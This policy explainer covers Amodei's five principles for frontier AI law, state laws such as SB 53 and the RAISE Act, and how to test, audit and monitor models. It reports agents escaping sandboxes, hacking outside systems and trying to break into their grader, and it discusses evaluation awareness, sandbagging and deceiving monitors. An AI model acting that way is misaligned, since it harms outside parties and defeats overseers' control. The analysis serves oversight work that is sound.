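# Dario Amodei's five principles for US frontier AI legislation

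## What Amodei proposed and what led to it

Dario Amodei's five principles outline a US federal law on the most capable AI models. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He set out the principles on November 30, 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its shares had begun trading eleven days before the essay appeared. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record, with proceeds of $81 billion.

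A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that anyone has reached, and a frontier company is a company that trains such models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes much of Amodei's wording on what the law should require:

1. Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks every time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
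2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: outside assessors would work inside each frontier company, with roughly the access an employee has, and check its safety practices.
4. A speed limit on AI that improves AI: a company would have to wait for a fixed period before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable.
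5. Pacing the frontier: the law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI*. A hospital or software firm that only uses Claude would have no duties under it. Amodei wrote the outline with Congress in mind, but he also intends the principles for state laws and laws in other countries.

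### How a model gets from training to the public

All five principles reach into the time before any customer has touched the model, so it helps to know what happens then.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data, which produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Further training then shapes how the model behaves and what tasks it can do. Once the model is useful, the company's own staff typically use it to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. The model often acts on the company's computers by itself during this work. The company may release the model to customers later, or not at all.

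Each of these is a separate decision, but they are easily confused, and press reports of the essay disagree about which one Anthropic delayed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the same six weeks as a delay to a model's public release and to its use by employees. The difference matters because there is no model to steal or to misbehave before pretraining, whereas a finished but unreleased model may already be in use inside the company.

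A model can cause harm before it is released. Johnson recalls that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Someone can also steal a model by copying its weights, and would then have it without the filters and monitoring that the company runs around it. Parekh (2026), in the second *AI* post, argues for assessing internal models because they can go wrong or be stolen as easily as released ones. The company can also use the model to build a stronger one, which a rule that applied only at release would not prevent. Of the familiar dangers, only misuse by paying customers has to wait for release.

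### The September essay

Eleven weeks earlier, Amodei had argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was the speed of AI progress, which had increased greatly since roughly that summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next generation. This process is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It is a matter of degree, and every frontier company already does some of it. In full RSI, models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei feared that RSI, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

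The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was slight. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has an unusually good view of the technology, but this is still one person's forecast. The incident itself supports the narrower point that agents of this kind will do serious things nobody told them to do.

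In Amodei's view, a slowdown that gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger models might fail. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn more from them. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress.

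The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example, and compared the role to that of bank supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
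2. Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support, agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination on AI safety with authoritarian governments, China above all, while keeping their export controls.

Within days, Karpf (2026) sharply criticized the bank comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in can watch and report, but cannot make the company do anything. Karpf's broader complaint was that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are. By November Amodei was making a similar argument. In the passages Stanton quotes, he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large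 technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

### What carried over, and what is new

The embedded evaluators went into the November outline almost unchanged, except that a statute would now require them of every frontier company.

According to Parekh, Amodei had floated two methods in September for jointly governing the pace of AI development. One was to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. The other was to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, with a "qualified agency" in charge of them, because they give companies an incentive to make their models safer. A company can get past a threshold by doing so, whereas a cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike. Johnson reports that Amodei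 suggested giving the role to the federal AI center in the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

Coordination with China did not become one of the five principles, and hardly could have, because an act of Congress cannot bind the Chinese government. Amodei keeps export controls in the essay as a companion policy.

The waiting period is the newest piece. In September Amodei gave RSI as a reason for slowing down, but none of the three steps was a rule specifically for it. Parekh believes the waiting period is the first such proposal from the head of a frontier company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports a suggested length of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period itself.

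Risk assessment and mandatory testing have a longer history at Anthropic. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied a policy framework in June 2026, already held that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. The framework, written mainly for the US federal government, would require developers of the most capable models to test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). In November, Amodei stresses the timing. Anthropic had long favored risk assessments for models that go on sale, and he now wants one when training starts and another when internal use starts. He also wants the government to be able to stop a training run. Parekh reads that power, combined with the capability thresholds, as close to a license to train, and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention.

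### The premise, and Mowshowitz's objection to it

Amodei's proposals rest on the claim that the danger from AI depends on the choices people make, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how well the developer has tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become very small. If the risks were fixed, a law requiring tests and delays would not reduce them, and the only question would be whether to build AI at all.

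The same claim is part of why he opposes stopping AI development entirely, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are large. He also believes safe development is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that careless developers can make things worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he does not accept that competent operations and moderate caution would bring the risk from far more capable systems down to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe that it would, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy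 of competing at the frontier and pulling other companies toward better safety practices by example. If the best practice on offer is still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz holds, then Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race to promote a standard that will not protect anyone.

Mowshowitz's objection seems right about the essay's opening, which explains why choices matter but gives very little reason to think the choices now available are good enough. The objection is weaker against the proposed law, because someone who expects safety methods to fail could still want thresholds that block any model without adequate safety. If the methods failed, the industry could not move past the thresholds. That works only if the tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous one and the agency is willing to keep saying no for a long time, so Mowshowitz's doubt still applies to the tests and the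 agency.

### What a drafter would still have to write

No statutory text exists for the five principles, which Amodei calls an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". They are easy to confuse with a separate draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that *Politico* published on October 16. Anthropic's draft was based on the company's earlier framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out the pacing ideas because they were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Six weeks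 later, Amodei had named and ordered the ideas but had not yet put them into policy language.

The largest gap is the word "frontier". "At or near the frontier" fairly describes a handful of companies but is too vague for a court to apply. A drafter could define the frontier by distance from the best existing model. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a margin of six months would probably cover all of them and a margin of two weeks perhaps only one. But a model dangerous enough to need a government halt in 2026 would drop out of the law within a year or two because others had overtaken it, even though it was still just as dangerous. The alternative is a fixed line, such as an amount of computing power or a test score. More companies would cross it every year as training got cheaper, including many that Amodei does not mean to cover. The drafter would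 also have to decide whether a frontier company's smaller models count.

Other terms need the same treatment:

- when training "begins", given that companies make many small trial runs before a large one, and whether internal deployment begins with the first researcher to try the model or with its general use by staff;
- which incidents are "serious", and how soon a company must disclose them;
- what makes a risk "unacceptable", and what procedure the government must follow before it blocks a model (Amodei asks for a well-defined one, which leaves the defining to Congress);
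- how much access "roughly employee-like" is;
- how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies to it, and which uses count as improving future models;
- which capabilities have thresholds, who measures them, and how much added safety is enough to match;
- which agency decides, and what penalty a company faces if it ignores the decision.

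## Risk assessments and incident reports

The first principle covers risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents. It is the closest of the five to existing law. Amodei links to California's SB 53 when discussing it, and Parekh describes that law and its New York counterpart as the templates Amodei wants to strengthen. Parekh adds that sensitive details would go to independent evaluators or regulators, which implies that the public would get the rest.

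### What California and New York require

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

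Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

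A large developer has to produce three documents:

- **A framework**, published on its website, which explains how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- **A transparency report**, published no later than the release of each new model, with summaries of the company's risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
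- **A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use**, sent confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking these rules. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

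New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word in many places, including the coverage thresholds, the definitions and the three documents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

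Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company has 72 hours to report an incident after it knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also give a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature.

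AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53 as "trust but verify" in their 2026 paper of that name. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk practices and collects evidence to check them. Neither California nor New York sets a maximum level of risk, so a company that honestly reports an alarming risk and follows its own framework has complied.

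### One model, three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer with offices in both states starts training a model, Heron, in January 2027. Its staff begin using Heron in April, and customers get it in August. The company has released frontier models before, so its framework is already on its website.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Amodei's first principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | No new assessment; the existing framework applies | Same, plus a current disclosure statement on file | Risk assessment of the planned model |
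| April: internal use starts | Summary of any internal-use assessment in the next quarterly filing | Same | New risk assessment |
| August: release | Published report with summaries of risk assessments | Same | No new trigger; Anthropic already favored assessments of released models |

The April row is less clear than it looks, because both statutes require a summary of "any" assessment, which does not by itself oblige the company to carry one out that month. The obligation comes indirectly, through the company's framework, which must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally. If the company has promised a review before anyone uses a new model, skipping it is a violation. If it has promised one only before company-wide use, fifty researchers can start using Heron immediately. The state might also learn of this late, since a company that filed its last summary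 at the end of March would not owe another until the end of June.

The principle would add an assessment at the start of training, which neither state requires, and would tie the internal assessment to a date that the company could not change through its framework. It would also make incidents public, while the two states keep them confidential. A drafter would still have to set the deadlines and penalties and decide how much of each assessment the company must publish.

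### Which incidents are serious

In May, let's say, Heron gets out of its sandbox (a closed environment for testing), breaks into a supplier's server and does $200,000 of damage. Whether the company has to report this depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in both states and covers four cases:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
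- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Heron injured nobody and the damage is far below a billion dollars, so only the last case could apply, and only if Heron deceived its developer. If it only found and used an existing hole, the company probably doesn't have to file a report.

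There is a similar gap for theft. If a thief copies Heron's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the theft is not a critical safety incident, although theft is one of the main reasons to worry about internal models. California's legislature has already written a broader definition of the term for a separate chapter of SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers. That definition also covers a theft that causes only property damage.

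*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent escapes like Heron's. The November 18 announcement presents recommendations for wider incident reporting and for independent testing at every stage from training to release. These are not yet law. In August, OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

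A federal drafter could define a serious incident by the type of event, regardless of the harm it caused. Any copying of model weights, unauthorized entry into an outside system, or successful evasion of monitoring would count. If models often misbehave in small ways, however, the agency would have to find the important reports among many minor ones. A two-level rule might handle this by requiring a quick confidential report for every such event and a public notice for the worse ones. It would also fit Amodei's distinction between public disclosure and sensitive details, since a full account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape.

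Public notice would be a change, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Companies might not have to report everything twice, since each state can accept compliance with federal incident rules that are at least as strict as its own, though New York would still require a copy.

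### How to assess a model that does not exist

When training starts in January, Heron has no weights to test. The company knows how much computing power and data it will use, what training methods it has planned, who will have access and how it will store the weights. It can assess its security from this straight away, but it can only forecast what Heron will be able to do.

The company can make the forecast from smaller models. It trains a series of them by the same recipe, with perhaps a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the full model's computing power, and extends the trend. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for a particular dangerous skill. In a cyberattack with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and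 at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. The model improves steadily at each step, but anyone who measures only completed attacks will see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. A forecast should therefore track the steps as well as the whole task.

An extrapolation to future models could still be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic had already extrapolated to future models in a section of its earlier risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

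The other source of evidence is testing Heron while it is still being trained. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can test them for dangerous skills. A copy from the middle of pretraining has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, so a simple test will understate what it could do. The company can partly correct for this by giving the copy a little of that later training before the test.

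A workable rule would probably combine the two. In January the company would file a forecast with an upper limit for each dangerous capability. It would then test saved copies of the model at set points, and stop to reassess if one passed a limit. To keep companies from setting every limit needlessly high, the law could require safeguards strong enough for the limit they choose. Companies would then have to weigh the expense of stronger safeguards from the first day against the risk of an interruption if they set a limit too low.

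The law should not punish an honest forecast that turns out wrong. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk includes a suitable exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

### What a company's own assessment contains

Anthropic already publishes two kinds of assessment. A system card accompanies each release and mainly covers the model. A risk report also covers the security and safeguards around Anthropic's models, and in February 2026 the company said it expected to publish one every three to six months.

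The August report describes the situation as of July 15. It concentrates on three catastrophic threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also covers "Model 2", an internal model that is slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. So Anthropic has published an assessment of an internal model without a law requiring it, though on a schedule it chose itself.

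The report's longest argument concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acting against its developers' intentions could cause very large damage. Anthropic breaks the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. If such pervasive misalignment were present, Anthropic rates a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The conclusion therefore depends more on the absence of this misalignment than on safeguards to contain it. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that the misalignment is absent.

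Its overall rating for this risk was "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

### Companies that grade themselves

The obvious objection is that Anthropic chose the questions, ran the tests and rated the risk itself. The February report lends this some support. By then, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests to measure. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, its finding about their capabilities therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The risk rating depended on this finding, and the survey was weak evidence for it.

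Still, Anthropic does report bad news about itself. In an August report, it raised its own risk rating and disclosed a serious lapse. Its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that only wanted to look good would have left this out. But the public learned of the gap months after it ended, and even honest self-assessment gives people no way to tell whether there are other lapses that Anthropic has missed.

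Outside review would help, and it is practical, as METR showed when it reviewed the February report with access to a nonpublic document from Anthropic. In April Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of its board, to request such reviews. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request a review of the August report, and wants it to request one next time.

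State law does little about the problem so far. Companies can face penalties for misleading statements and for breaking their own frameworks, but they write the frameworks, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. Under a bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers would still write their own frameworks, but an outside verifier would check their compliance with them every year and identify where they need more detail. From 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation.

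## Mandatory testing and the power to block a model

Under Amodei's second principle, as Stanton quotes it, someone other than the developer would test each frontier model for biology, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and for "other key national security risks". The government could block a model if the tests showed an "unacceptable risk to the public".

Current US law does not go nearly this far. Illinois's new frontier law requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but federal testing is voluntary. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading companies agreed to submit models before release to a federal group that tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. The administration did not disclose what it would do about a bad result. A June 2026 executive order added a classified process for assessing frontier models, which is also formally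 voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### From airplanes to training runs

Amodei first made the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay Anthropic published in June. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His preferred precedent was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

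*Coordinated Pausing* had already described a scheme in which the law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. But the industry had not agreed on this approach. In OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, the evaluator could not block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

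Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress between the June proposal and the November outline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the bill's conditions for blocking a model, and Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft.

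| | June proposal | October draft bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An agency, or private organizations it authorizes | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Agencies, or organizations they license |
| Risks | Cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, "other key national security risks" |
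| What the government could block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, internal deployment or training |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |

In June, Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to four named risks and asked for protection against political favoritism. The November list is open-ended, so an administration that disliked a company could probably describe its complaint as a national security risk. A drafter could keep the open-ended list for testing but limit the blocking power to the risks it names. Automated research is no longer on the list, presumably because the waiting period now deals with it.

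The November outline also lets the government act much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this: the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and tests on the finished model could not have caught it. A drafter would have to word the blocking power carefully. The definition of "deploy" in the House bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from making a model available to a third party, and a blocking power that relied on that sense alone would miss a model the company kept to itself.

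The airplane comparison fits the earlier power better than the new power over training. A manufacturer can build a prototype without the FAA's permission but needs a certificate to fly it. By that analogy, the government would first step in when a company deploys a model internally. A power over training is closer to the law on nuclear material, which a company may not even possess without a license. In June, Amodei himself wrote that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but that he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. Five months later he proposed something close to such rules, and Parekh notes that the agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent risk.

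The evidence for such an order would also differ. Tests on saved copies of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, could justify stopping its training midway, but a refusal to let training begin would have to rest on the risk assessment.

### Three tests for one model

Amodei's outline does not prescribe particular tests. The three below are simplified versions of common kinds, with invented numbers.

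For biology, the tester could run a controlled trial in which two hundred people with some scientific training but no experience with dangerous pathogens attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half are allowed to search the internet, and the other half are also allowed to use a version of Heron that does not refuse requests. If 12 of the first hundred and 31 of the second succeed, the tester can be fairly confident that Heron raises the success rate by between 8 and 30 percentage points. A large gain on a task close to real weapons work would count against the model. The trial cannot determine how large a gain is too large, which is a policy decision.

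For cybersecurity, the tester builds a copy of a company's network, with ordinary defenses, and gives Heron access to one machine. Heron has to reach a protected database on another. The tester records how many steps Heron completes, how often it reaches the database and what the attempts cost. If Heron succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts at $500 each, a successful break-in costs on average about $2,800 in computing power, which many criminals could afford. That would count against the model. A bigger budget for each attempt might change the result, so the rules should fix the budget in advance.

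Loss of control calls for a different kind of test. For example, Heron has to repair a program but lacks permission to open one of the files. The tester leaves an administrator's password where Heron will find it, and the instructions forbid using other people's passwords. Over several hundred variations, the tester counts how often Heron uses the password and how often it leaves this out of its report. Any concealed use would be a bad sign. But even if Heron never uses the password in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that came across 100,000 such opportunities a month at work might take 1,000 of them.

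A model with a dangerous ability may still be acceptable to release if safeguards keep users from reaching that ability. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic, in a defense of the October draft that Mowshowitz reproduces, describes the target as a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The biology tester would therefore also have skilled people try to get past Heron's filters. Filters would not stop a thief who copied the weights from using the ability, so a decision on internal deployment should depend much more on the company's security.

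Testing can cause harm too. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. An outside tester would need a closed environment at least as secure as the developer's, which would be hard for a small organization to provide.

### Who gets a license to test

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, already proposes licensing private bodies, called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), to audit frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the federal AI center would license and oversee them. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to LawAI.

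The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests do not yet exist and that a licensed industry of private testers would draw investment and talent into developing them. That seems plausible for cybersecurity and loss of control, but in biology a government agency has access to classified knowledge about weapons that a startup would struggle to get.

Private testers may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. The October draft allowed such payment as long as it did not depend on the results, but a lenient tester can still expect to be rehired. Charlie Bullock, an AI law specialist quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors under that draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz adds that the tester the company picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

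In its June framework, Anthropic had called this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment looks like the better remedy, because a license sets only a minimum standard, and a company could still look for the most lenient evaluator that meets it.

Licensing could also shut out the people who currently know most about testing. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for IVOs that people involved in writing a bill had described in conversation:

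- an IVO must be a for-profit organization;
- it may not hire former employees of a frontier company until a cooling-off period has passed, even if they own no shares in it;
- it may not take money from funders with ties to a frontier company.

The post warns that such rules might exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, though not every condition would affect every group. METR is a nonprofit, so the first condition would be enough to rule it out. A cooling-off period would be a problem because people who know how a frontier company trains its models have usually worked at one. The funding rule might exclude any group with a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, because Dustin Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.

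This is a second-hand account of private conversations, and the conditions may never appear in a bill. Two of them still reflect a reasonable concern, because a tester whose main funder profits when Anthropic does well has a conflict of interest when it tests Anthropic, and perhaps also when it tests a rival. But a drafter could address that by barring the tester from testing those companies. The for-profit condition is much harder to defend, since a business that depends on fees from the companies it tests has more reason to please them than a nonprofit with other income.

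### When a model suspects a test

Even if the tester is independent and competent, Heron may detect that the password test is a test. Apollo Research lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, as one of the three main limitations of testing a finished model shortly before release.

Frequent suspicion of being tested undermines a pass mark, even though a model that suspects a test might behave no differently. Suppose the law lets a model pass if the tester can show, with 95% confidence, that it breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of runs. A model with no violations in 1,000 runs passes easily, since its true rate is probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of about 7%. The tester would need around 7,500 runs to collect the 300 without suspicion needed to meet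 the 1% limit, and in some of those the model might have suspected a test without putting it into words.

If a model suspected it was being tested just as often during everyday work, its behavior in tests could be a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere. A regulator should therefore ask for the same count from records of real internal use. Without that comparison, a high count in tests is a reason to distrust a good result, but it does not show how far off the result is.

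Test results that show a dangerous ability are more reliable than results that show none, because a model might deliberately do poorly on a biology or hacking test but cannot fake a successful break-in. In the password test, even a failure is somewhat ambiguous, because the model might break a rule on the assumption that the situation is unreal.

The tests can often show that a model is dangerous but can rarely show that it is safe, so the law has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. The wording that Stanton quotes lets the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk", which suggests that a model may be released unless someone demonstrates the danger. Under drug law, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that the product is safe enough to sell. The permissive rule would allow any model whose dangerous tendencies the tests failed to reveal, while the strict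 rule, taken literally, might block every frontier model.

Aviation regulators can apply a strict rule because they know how to interpret their test results. An airliner's wing must generally withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, a margin that long experience supports, but AI testers have no comparable figure.

Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act when an evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation, without first proving that the model was dangerous. A drafter could add another ground: that the model recognized the tests too often for the results to mean much. This would give companies a reason to help make tests realistic. They might also train the model not to mention that it may be in a test, so the law would have to forbid that.

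### Evidence besides the tests

The decision whether to block a model need not depend on a test alone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Heron's developer might claim that the model has never used a forbidden password during internal deployment, and an evaluator could check the logs. If the developer also claimed that its monitoring would catch such misuse, the evaluator could add a hundred simulated break-ins to the logs and count the alerts. Neither check depends on Heron failing to recognize a test. Researchers can also sometimes find internal signs that a model suspects it is being tested, weaken them, and see whether its behavior gets worse.

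These methods also have limits. Logs contain only what the company recorded, and simulated break-ins may be cruder than anything a capable model would try. The evaluator needs far more access than someone who receives a finished model for two weeks of testing. A judgment based on several kinds of evidence is harder to write into a statute than a score, and it gives officials more discretion, which the company could contest in court.

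It would, however, let the government issue a more useful order. If the monitoring missed 40 of the 100 simulated break-ins, the agency could halt Heron's internal deployment until the company had fixed the monitoring and an evaluator had repeated the check. The company would know what to repair, whereas a failing mark on the password test might only encourage it to train Heron to pass.

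## Independent evaluators inside the companies

The third principle would put independent evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. Checking a company's logs, or planting simulated break-ins in them, requires someone who works on the premises. The evaluators would also check safety practices and report incidents. In September, Amodei wanted them to help assess the alignment of both finished models and the process that produces them.

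### What an evaluator can see from inside

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. They see much more than a tester who receives a finished model and learns how it behaves in tests.

An evaluator inside the company could read Heron's risk forecast in January and ask the people who wrote it what they had left out. In April she could check that the monitoring was running before the first researchers got access. She could find the May break-in at the supplier in the logs or hear about it in the office, even though the company probably would not have to report it under state law. An outside tester who got Heron in July might receive a version that the company had since trained not to do this, and never learn about the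 break-in.

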